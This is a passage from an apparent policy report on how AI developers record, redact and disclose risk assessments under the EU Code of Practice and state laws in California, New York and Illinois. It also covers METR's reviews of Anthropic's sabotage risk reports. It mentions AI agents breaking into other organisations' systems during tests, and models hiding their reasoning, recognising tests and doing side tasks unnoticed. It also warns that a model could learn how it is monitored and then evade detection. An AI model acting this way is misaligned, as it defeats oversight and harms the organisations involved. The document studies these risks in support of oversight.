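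OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Next Web, which published her article, had not verified that report. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November.

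ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) covers an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained its new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She called information requests the first step and an investigation a possible next one, which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

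*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Commission spokesperson who said the new questions also cover how the companies changed their risk assessments after the incidents. A company could answer this easily if it had frozen the version of its assessment behind each release and could compare the old and new versions. Otherwise it would have to reconstruct its earlier reasoning, and the AI Office could not check the reconstruction.

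It isn't settled whether the AI Office can ask about AI models that companies are still testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Signatories have agreed to manage risks throughout development, but the Code is voluntary. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might not be able to make a company hand over the risk model for an unreleased AI model.

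### The levels of access

The Code gives each reader a different part of the record, on different terms.

| Reader | What the reader gets | When | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Safety and Security Framework (Measure 1.4) | Within five business days of the company's final approval | Nothing |
| AI Office | Model Report (Measure 7.7) | By the time the AI model goes on the market, and within five business days of a confirmed update | Only what national security law requires |
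| AI Office | Detailed records (Measure 10.1) | On request | No removals specified |
| Outside evaluators | The AI model, including a version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5) | After release | Not applicable, but evaluators have to protect user data and follow a disclosure procedure |
| Public | Summaries of the Framework and the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk | Whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

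The Framework describes how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company has to approve the Framework at least two weeks before it puts the AI model on the market, so the AI Office should know the criteria before the release. This makes it harder for a company to choose its threshold after seeing the result. The protection is weaker for updates, because a company could amend its Framework the day before a release and the AI Office might not learn of it for a week, though the company would have to log and explain the change.

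Under Measure 4.1, companies define risk tiers by what an AI model can do, and may add risk estimates if they wish. In the ransomware example, the limit could be "breaks into 80% of the practice networks" instead of "$50 million of added loss". An AI model that scored 60% would be below the limit whatever the loss. The developer would still have to estimate the risk and take it into account, along with a safety margin, but a reviewer could not reproduce the decision by recomputing the loss alone.

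In the Model Report, a developer can't withhold elicitation prompts from the AI Office as trade secrets, or classifier weaknesses as hazardous information. It has to rely on the AI Office's duty of confidentiality under Article 78 to protect them. The national security exception might cover a US company's results on nuclear weapons, for example, if US law classifies them. The Code doesn't require the company to describe what it removed under this exception, so the AI Office might not know what kind of evidence is missing.

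A company may also deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report straight away. The interim report has to justify the release and describe any material changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave out the risk estimates, test results and sample outputs. Customers could therefore be using the AI model for three weeks before the AI Office sees that evidence.

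The records that companies supply on request fall into two groups. The first contains detailed descriptions of the AI model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the model evaluations and the safeguards. Companies must keep these up to date and retain them for at least ten years after release. The second covers the processes, measures and key decisions behind the risk assessment, and the reasons for choosing particular methods. Companies don't have to keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. The ten-year rule appears between the two lists in the Code, so it's unclear whether it covers the second.

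A risk calculation would mostly belong to the second group. If the AI Office asks in 2029 about a decision from 2026, the company may have to assemble the file from old emails and former employees' memories. The file doesn't have to be peer reviewed, unlike a nuclear operator's archive.

Incident files have their own retention period of at least five years. Developers have to report the basic facts of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their AI model was involved, and follow up with a root cause analysis. If a developer used its incident reports to estimate how often its safeguards fail, a reviewer in the seventh year could still request the description of its model evaluations but might find the incident data deleted.

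Outside evaluators get access to the AI model rather than the risk model. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the AI model's written reasoning where available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator could rerun the 40 practice networks or show that better prompts raise the score, but Measure 3.5 doesn't entitle the evaluator to read the mapping that turned the score into a probability of 0.3.

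Developers also have to use independent evaluators in their own assessments, or explain in the Model Report why an exception in Appendix 3.5 applied. Evaluators' reports go into the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. An evaluator can also directly send the AI Office its own description of the access it had. This is useful because a developer might call a week with a weakened version of the model "extensive access".

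A rival's advisers may also read parts of the record, possibly including a developer's full risk model. If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, the accused company can see the documents in the Commission's file, which might include papers from other developers. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the company may read them without redactions but can't pass them on. In exceptional cases, the Commission can refuse this access if the likely harm outweighs the company's right to a full defence.

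In such proceedings the Commission can make companies justify each trade secret claim document by document and describe every passage they black out. If a company doesn't do this, the Commission may assume that the document contains nothing confidential. A similar rule would have helped Oregon with the thousands of trade secret claims it received from drug companies, but the Commission's rule applies only once it has opened a case.

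### What the Model Report contains about risk

Measures 7.2 and 7.3 set out what a developer must report about its assessment. The middle column shows what a developer might write in the ransomware example, and the last column shows what it could still leave out.

| Required content | In the ransomware example | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin | The added loss is $37.5 million, which leaves a margin of $12.5 million | The calculation |
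| Foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail | Attackers get into networks more than about 36% of the time | How the developer would find out |
| Assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the AI model and build it into products | Sixty criminal groups, each making 50 attempts a year | Assumptions about the victims, such as the 0.5 chance that intruders spread through a network |
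| Results of the risk modelling | A description of the attack steps and the total | The inputs, combining rule and code |
| Risk estimates with reasons, comparing the risk with safeguards in place against that of the fully elicited AI model | "Moderate" with safeguards, "high" without | Any number |
| All relevant model evaluation results, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and human baselines | 60% on 40 networks, against 28 networks for professional testers | The mapping from 60% to 0.3 |
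| At least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation | Five of the 120 transcripts | The other 115, unless the AI Office asks for more |

The conditions that would void the justification are the Code's closest equivalent to the "what would overturn it" field in an assumption register. If one of them is met, the developer has to update its Model Report. In the invoice fraud example, a developer could write that its justification fails if staff phone suppliers about fewer than 53% of the AI-written requests they believe. Writing only "if the threat landscape changes significantly" might also satisfy the measure, but nobody could tell when that condition had been met.

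The developer also has to explain its assumptions about how people will use the AI model. This covers the scope assumption that only experienced criminals will send fraudulent emails. It may not cover the assumption that accounts staff will phone to check, because that concerns the victims. The developer might mention the phone checks when it justifies the estimate, but it could also justify the estimate in general terms and leave them out.

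The samples have to be random, so a developer can't pick its best transcripts, and it also has to include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. But five random transcripts can miss a problem. If the AI model gave up suspiciously early in 12 of the 120 transcripts from the practice networks, there is a 58% chance that a random five would include none of the 12. With 30 transcripts, the chance would be under 3%. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number, and it probably should for any test that decides a release.

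A company has to send an updated Model Report for each of its most capable AI models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. It also has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, for instance after a serious incident.

Anthropic's contractor platforms show how much discretion this leaves companies. An assessment that overlooked the platforms looks materially inaccurate, which the Code gives as a reason for an update. But Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the original rating, so it could have claimed that its justification had not been undermined. The Code requires companies to complete an update within a reasonable time after such a discovery, with no fixed deadline. The five business days for notifying the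 AI Office begin after the company approves the new version.

### Can the AI Office recompute the estimate?

The Code's glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results using the same input data" and the same computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This matches what earlier sections call recomputation. It is almost the National Academies' definition, except that the Code applies it only to model evaluations. In the ransomware example, it covers the 60% result on the practice networks but not the step from 60% to 0.3 or the multiplication that produces $37.5 million.

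Even for model evaluations, developers can choose how to show reproducibility. The glossary's examples are having an independent party repeat the test and securely releasing the data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, but a developer could use another method.

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it allows several formats for the estimate, including a qualitative score such as "moderate" or a matrix cell labelled "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A signatory that reported its experts' answers in the voice fraud example as "moderate" would meet the measure, even though the mean of those answers is above the threshold and the median is below it.

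The Code arguably requires more. Signatories have promised to use methods for risk modelling and risk estimation that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. They must also include in the Model Report "any information relevant to understanding" the results of their analysis. The AI Office could argue that nobody can understand a total without knowing its inputs and the rule for combining them. One of the Code's recitals supports this argument because it requires the Code to be interpreted according to its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

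The wording of Measure 7.3, however, supports a narrower reading, under which developers don't have to describe their risk modelling method. For model evaluations, the developer has to describe how it ran the tests, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the AI model's abilities. For risk modelling, it has to provide "a description of the results". Since the drafters required a method for evaluations, a company can reasonably conclude that they chose not to require one for risk modelling. Unless the AI Office issues guidance, the narrower reading will probably prevail, because it fits the text and costs companies less.

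Measure 10.1 narrows the gap a little. The choice between the mean and the median in the voice fraud example is arguably a key decision in the risk assessment, and the developer would then have to account for it on request. But the measure doesn't mention the inputs, the code, the random seed or the values that people changed by hand. A developer could truthfully reply that its panel met, discussed the evidence and agreed on "moderate", and nobody could recompute the rating from that reply.

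The AI Act gives regulators broader powers than the Code does. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over documentation and any additional information needed to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office could use this power to obtain the spreadsheet behind a risk estimate, if one exists, and the developer risks a fine if it sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the developer never made a spreadsheet, the AI Office would learn only that, and would have to argue that the absence itself breaches Article 55.

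Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate an AI model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the information it has gathered is insufficient. Under the implementing act, access can include the source code, the weights and the systems that host the AI model, and it may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which helps them catch a developer that prepares for particular tests. This access covers the AI model and the systems around it, which do not include a table of attackers' chances of success.

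The AI Office is therefore better equipped to re-estimate a developer's risk figure than to recompute it. With the weights, it could rerun the practice networks, use stronger prompts, ask its own panel what the score implies and arrive at its own figure. But without a record of the developer's inputs, it could not tell why the two figures differed. Articles 91 and 92 give it access to records and AI models, but not to a calculation that was never recorded. The simplest fix would be to extend the Code's definition of reproducibility to risk estimates and add the calculation file to the list in Measure 10.1. The experts who led the drafting recommended a review about every two years, so the first would be due in mid-2027.

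The AI Office would also need enough staff to apply a better rule. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. If ten companies each had one leading AI model, the six-monthly updates alone could bring 20 Model Reports a year, or one for every two people working on safety. One of them might recompute a well-documented calculation in a few days, but re-estimation would take far longer.

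A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission says panel members have signed confidentiality declarations. It can appoint them to evaluate an AI model without a public call, but it has to consider whether an expert had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. This requirement protects independence, but it may rule out some of the few people who know how developers build their risk models.

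Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results, among other things. Their warning fits the text of the Code, although verification would also require companies to keep evidence that officials could check.

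### Exemptions

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may include less detail in their Model Reports to reflect their size. This is reasonable for descriptions of company processes but harder to defend for the risk calculation, because a small developer's AI model can be as dangerous as a large developer's, and saving a spreadsheet takes little effort.

The broader exemption is for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, an AI model has to meet three conditions.

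- The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The AI model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference between the two would materially increase the risk.

If an AI model qualifies for the exemption, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary or provide outside evaluators with the access described in Measure 3.5. If it qualifies for every risk the developer identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the exemption applies.

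The reference model can be one that the developer put on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out before then, and Reed and colleagues found large gaps in the public reports on all three. A developer could therefore justify an exemption by comparing its model with one whose risk analysis nobody outside the company has been able to check. Today's leading models would score far above those three, so for now the exemption probably helps mainly with smaller releases.

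A newer AI model can also become a reference once it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. The conditions above seem to allow a chain in which each AI model is slightly more capable than the last and each step counts as negligible. Developers should therefore record the scores of both the first and the latest reference in the chain.

### What the public gets

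Measure 10.2 doesn't specify who decides whether a public summary is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but can omit the assumptions, the thresholds and how the company tested the model. A reader of a minimal summary could learn that the risk of cyberattacks is "moderate" and that the company uses classifiers, without learning what "moderate" means.

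The Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but not their summaries, so readers have to look on each company's website. The summaries aren't easy to find there because the Code doesn't prescribe a title or format. A system card or risk report that a company already publishes for other reasons could serve as its summary. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rates the company's risks and describes safeguards, which is roughly what Measure 10.2 calls for, though Anthropic may not have written it for that purpose.

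Outside the company, only the AI Office can routinely compare such a document with the full Model Report. Only it could notice if a company published "low" but reported "moderate", or left the condition most likely to void its justification out of the published document. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to make that comparison or to publish the result.

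## Redacted public reports: what may be removed and on what terms

The EU Code lets a company publish a summary of its Model Report with sensitive material removed. Three US states have written rules on redaction, including the reasons a company may give and how long it must keep the original text.

### California's rule on black bars

California's SB 53 applies mainly to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 calculations. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new AI model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

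The company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A redaction with no explanation would therefore break the law. But the law doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be, so a note such as "figure removed to protect trade secrets" would probably be enough.

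A more serious weakness is that the rule covers redactions but not omissions. If a developer publishes its whole risk model with one probability blacked out, it has to explain the redaction and keep the original. If it publishes only a one-paragraph summary with no probabilities, it has redacted nothing, so on the law's wording it doesn't have to explain anything or keep the calculation. The rule is therefore hardest on the companies that publish the most, which gives cautious companies a reason to publish only a summary.

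The rule also gives no official the right to read the unredacted text. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports on the risks of AI models companies use in-house, but these are summaries too, and developers can choose their own schedule for sending them.

Some risk models are not covered by the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ransomware example adds $37.5 million a year across 75 attacks, so a developer could leave it out of the transparency report entirely. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

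Before lawmakers passed SB 53, the governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more and outsiders can check their safety claims. SB 53 does much more to promote publication than to enable outside checks. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any.

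### New York's replication rule and its repeal

New York came close to requiring records that a reviewer could have used. The version that the governor signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to record their safety tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records for as long as the AI model was in use plus five years. State officials could also ask for the developer's safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it.

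Neither provision survived the amendment that the governor negotiated with lawmakers and signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53, including the redaction rule. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

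Like the EU Code's definition of reproducibility, the lost replication rule covered tests but not the step from a test score to a risk estimate. It also gave nobody a clear right to read the records, because officials had a right of access only to the protocol. Its main effect would have been to ensure that the records existed if an investigator or a court demanded them. That would still have been valuable, since even the EU's AI Office can't obtain records that a company never made.

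The amendment made one improvement by requiring developers to explain what they remove from a published protocol, which the 2025 text did not.

A replication rule could still return through regulation. The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples of such requirements concern incidents and frameworks rather than test records, but the list is open-ended.

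### The auditor in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 gives an independent auditor the right to read material that the public can't. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) describes its annual independent audit as the first that any state has required. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

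The Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor under those conditions could trace a probability to its source, but couldn't rerun a 100,000-draw simulation unless the company also provided a computer with the files on it.

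The audit tests whether the company complied with the law's transparency section, which includes following its own published framework. It doesn't test whether the risk estimate is right. A company whose framework promised to keep the inputs, code and random seed behind every estimate would have to show them to its auditor, so its audit would be harder than if it had promised only to "consider relevant evidence".

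The company then redacts the auditor's report and publishes it within 30 days, with a high-level summary. State officials can ask for the report, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy. The company could therefore redact an auditor's finding that a redaction was unjustified, provided it had one of the permitted grounds. The report must also describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. If the company leaves that passage intact, the public will learn whether the auditor read the unredacted text.

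| | California | New York, 2025 text | New York, as amended | Illinois, Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of each redaction | Character and justification | None | Character and justification | Character and justification |
| Who may read the unredacted text | Nobody named | State officials, for the safety protocol | Nobody named | The auditor |
| How long the company keeps it | Five years | Period of use plus five years | Five years | Five years, but period of use plus five for the audit report |
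| Test records | No rule | Enough detail to replicate the tests | No rule | No rule |

The retention periods could matter if an AI model stays in service for long. If a company redacts a report in 2027 and withdraws the model in 2034, in California it could delete the original in 2032, while people were still using the model. Under New York's 2025 text, it would have had to keep the original until 2039.

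### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and limits the dangers of its AI models. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the April 2026 policy commits Anthropic to publishing the reports with as few redactions as possible and giving outside reviewers a private version. METR used a private version to review part of the February report.

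Anthropic gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its two grounds for redacting its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. "Commercially sensitive" is broader than SB 53's "trade secret" and could cover an estimate that would merely embarrass the company. But Anthropic says it weighs sensitivity against the public benefit, whereas SB 53 doesn't require a California developer with a genuine trade secret to do so.

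A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so the promise would be firmer in a framework published under SB 53. The law requires the company to follow that framework and to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI relies instead on its Preparedness Framework, which lists the severe risks it tracks, and on system cards, the reports it publishes with new AI models. They don't mention a commitment by OpenAI to give reviewers a fuller version. System cards are also designed as summaries, so readers can't see where the company left something out, whereas a black bar in a Risk Report at least lets them see that something was removed.

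Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making a test easier to repeat. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed set of about 100,000 human-checked web documents instead of the live web so that others could reproduce it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford researchers, is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that companies in the 2025 edition scored 40 out of 100 on average. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their AI models. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite a nine-point fall in a weighted average for flagship developers, but don't explain the weights. The index covers transparency in general, so it's only a rough guide to risk models, and it doesn't measure how much of the missing information companies had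 good reason to withhold.

No developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the number of overlapping questions would hardly help an attacker. That number could, however, change a risk estimate. In the ransomware example, the AI model broke into 24 of 40 practice networks. If 12 of those 24 had appeared in its training data, excluding them would give a fairer score of 12 out of 28, or 43%. The developer's mapping would then give a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.3, and the added loss would fall from $37.5 million to $26.25 million. The overlap made the AI model look more dangerous than it was in this example, but it could make the model look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

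### Writing the full report first

State law requires only summaries, so a developer could write the summary and never produce anything longer. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that the developer first write a report for the regulator that is as complete as reasonably possible, then cut it down for the public. Their guide covers AI models that a company uses in-house, often weeks or months before release.

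The public summary may leave out information whose disclosure would harm intellectual property or public safety. The developer should also consider what a misbehaving AI model could learn from the report. For example, a model that learned how its developer monitors it might avoid detection more easily. Material on threats from employees goes into a separate confidential annex, because a list of access rules and monitoring tools would help an employee planning a theft.

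A technical annex gives the full method of every evaluation, including the prompts, the scoring criteria and the extra software around the AI model, so that auditors and other developers can reproduce the results. If the developer skips a type of evidence that the guide recommends, it has to explain why that evidence would be uninformative, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. For example, METR explained that it had left some sabotage tests out of its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 because the model wasn't capable enough for them to be necessary. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so a developer that followed the guide would explain its omissions as well as its redactions.

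The report should also include the strongest arguments against the developer's conclusion. A regulator could check these first when comparing the full report with the public summary, because they are probably what a company would most want to cut.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum. Their technical annex, like the EU Code's definition of reproducibility, covers only evaluations, so a standard based on their guide should add the calculation files.

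### Weakening a claim that nobody can check

Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal, described in the section on hazardous information, a research paper's authors would have to publish their evidence, show it to a confidential panel, or give up any claim that depended on it. The proposal also includes rules to stop authors from choosing whichever option suits them.

Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, the evidence for it and the level of access they want. For each claim, they would state which version of the AI model they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards and tools, and what remains uncertain. If the panel decided that the evidence was harmless enough to publish and the authors refused to publish it, the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label instead of "Confidentially Reviewed".

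A hypothetical panel reviews a paper claiming that an AI model is below a danger threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In its public statement, the panel finds the claim adequately supported. It adds that the automated grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of 200 sampled answers, and that the authors didn't allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold. The panel also reports that the authors tested the model without the software that lets it work through long tasks alone, and didn't check whether it recognised the test. This tells readers far more than "removed to protect public safety" would, without showing them any dangerous prompts.

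Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. Their replies are less convincing when applied to company reports than to conference papers.

- **Some evidence is too dangerous to release.** They reply that the scheme doesn't require public release, and that medical ethics boards already examine sensitive material in private. This seems right.
- **A confidential panel could leak, or become too close to the companies.** The scheme has fixed terms for panel members, access logs and a ban on local copies. Members would have to step aside from a submission if they had written a paper with its authors in the past five years. These rules would reduce the danger, but they would also exclude some of the few qualified people, and a log identifies a leaker only after the leak.
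- **Tests differ from real use, so repeating them proves little.** The reply is that a statement of the test conditions makes the difference traceable and limits the claim accordingly. In a risk model, the developer allows for that difference when it maps a test score to a probability, so the statement belongs beside the mapping.
- **Companies would stop submitting papers.** Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, readers have learned something about the claim. That is true of the claim, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing the same claim on its own website.
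- **Companies don't need a conference's approval to influence governments.** The reply is that companies submit their most important work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks, and that regulators recognise the difference.

The last reply fails for Risk Reports and system cards, because companies publish them without peer review. Someone would need the power to reject an unsupported conclusion. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "this AI model is below our threshold" isn't false merely because nobody can check it. A regulator could refuse to treat such a statement as evidence, or an Illinois auditor could list the conclusions that no outsider had reviewed.

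The workload looks manageable. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work for each paper, shared among five to seven people, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per person. A risk model with dozens of assumptions would take longer.

### The fraud estimate with one number removed

In the voice fraud example, criminals make 200 attempts a year, each success costs €0.4 million, and the developer's threshold is €5 million a year. Suppose the developer publishes its risk model but gives the success rate only as "1% to 10%". The expected loss then lies between €0.8 million and €8 million, so the public can't tell whether the AI model meets the threshold.

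The loss reaches €5 million when the success rate is 6.25%. The AI model passes at 5%, the median of the five experts' answers, and fails at 7.4%, the figure from the geometric mean of the odds. The published range includes both rates. If the developer used the median and published "4% to 6%" instead, the loss would lie between €3.2 million and €4.8 million. Readers still wouldn't know the exact rate, but they could see that the model passed.

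If a developer redacts the success rate but publishes the €4.0 million total, the number of attempts and the loss per success, anyone can work out that the rate is 5%. When a risk model multiplies its inputs, hiding one of them means blurring the total or another input as well.

Several narrow ranges can also combine into one that is too wide. If the developer published the rate exactly and gave the attempts as "160 to 240", the loss would lie between €3.2 million and €4.8 million. If it also gave the rate as a range, the loss would lie between about €2.6 million and €5.8 million, and readers again could not tell whether the AI model passed. A developer therefore has to calculate the range of the total after making all its redactions.

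In this example, the developer should probably print the 5%, which would be of little use to rivals or criminals. The arithmetic is the same for a biological scenario, but publishing the probability of one step there could be dangerous. A useful redaction note then has to give the reader enough to judge the conclusion without the missing number. If there were a good reason to hide the rate in the fraud example, the note might look like this.

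| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Removed content | The combined success rate and the five experts' answers. The combining rule, the median, is in the text. |
| Ground and expected harm | Public safety. The exact rate would help criminals compare this fraud with others. |
| Published substitute | 4% to 6% |
| Effect on the result | With all redactions applied, the loss is €3.2 million to €4.8 million. It would cross the threshold at a rate of 6.25%. |
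| Outside reader | A named reviewer read the original on 12 May 2027, confirmed that the rate is within the range, and agreed that the redaction was necessary. |
| Original | Frozen version, with its hash. The developer will keep it until five years after it withdraws the AI model. |
| Next review | May 2028, or earlier if the figure becomes public |

A report that redacts the median must also redact the experts' answers, because a reader could calculate the median from those answers and the combining rule. SB 53 requires only that the developer describe what was removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

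The effect on the result is the most useful field, but a developer may be unable to fill it in. If the narrowest range it could safely publish for the rate were 1% to 10%, it would have to write that the published figures don't show whether the AI model meets the threshold. It could still claim that the model passes if an outside reader had checked the original and confirmed this. If nobody outside the company had read the original, the developer should withdraw the claim, as Vishwarupe and colleagues would require of a paper.

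A dishonest developer could print "4% to 6%" when it had calculated 12.2%, the mean of the five answers. The public couldn't detect this from the note, but the outside reader could by opening the frozen version and checking that its hash matches the one in the note.

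## How reviewers check records the public cannot see

A redaction note can name an outside reader, but the public also needs to know what that reader saw and did with it. METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, describes both in its published reviews. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly judged whether the company's evidence and reasoning supported its conclusions, and none of them describes METR rerunning any of Anthropic's calculations.

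### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests.

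METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, in effect an assumption register that METR wrote and Anthropic filled in by confirming or denying each assumption. One assumption was that nobody had trained the AI model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to bring out the AI model's best performance.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the AI model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep its real reasoning out of the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

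METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, although one interview is limited evidence for a whole checklist. METR could see Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computation had gone into training Opus 4 than into earlier models, but couldn't directly verify it. That estimate was among the few items redacted from the public version that METR considered material to its own assessment.

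On 11 February 2026, Anthropic shared with METR a draft of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages missing from the public version. It also answered more than two dozen questions, some over several rounds of messages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

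Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, though it noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It thought publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could safely have released some information from one of them. The redacted content had little influence on METR's conclusions.

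The public also lacked information that Anthropic gave only in its replies to METR, which a check limited to the five marked redactions would have missed. The report cited a test of how well Opus 4.6 could finish a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. After that, METR worried slightly less about that result but slightly more that other experiments had undetected faults. It didn't review whether Anthropic should have published what it said in private.

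METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major disagreements were about the evidence. It suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of the tests as tests, and it thought Anthropic had shown too little to set an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. METR said it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

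Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, so METR also reviewed the new text and dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the first text. Publishing both versions lets readers see which faults the company fixed only because an outsider objected. They could not see this in 2025, when METR's issues fell from 23 to 12 before publication and readers saw the details of only the remaining 12.

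Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review but didn't. METR reworded only one minor issue, to reveal less about the AI model's training. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a failure to publish it would have been noticeable.

### A survey of sixteen employees

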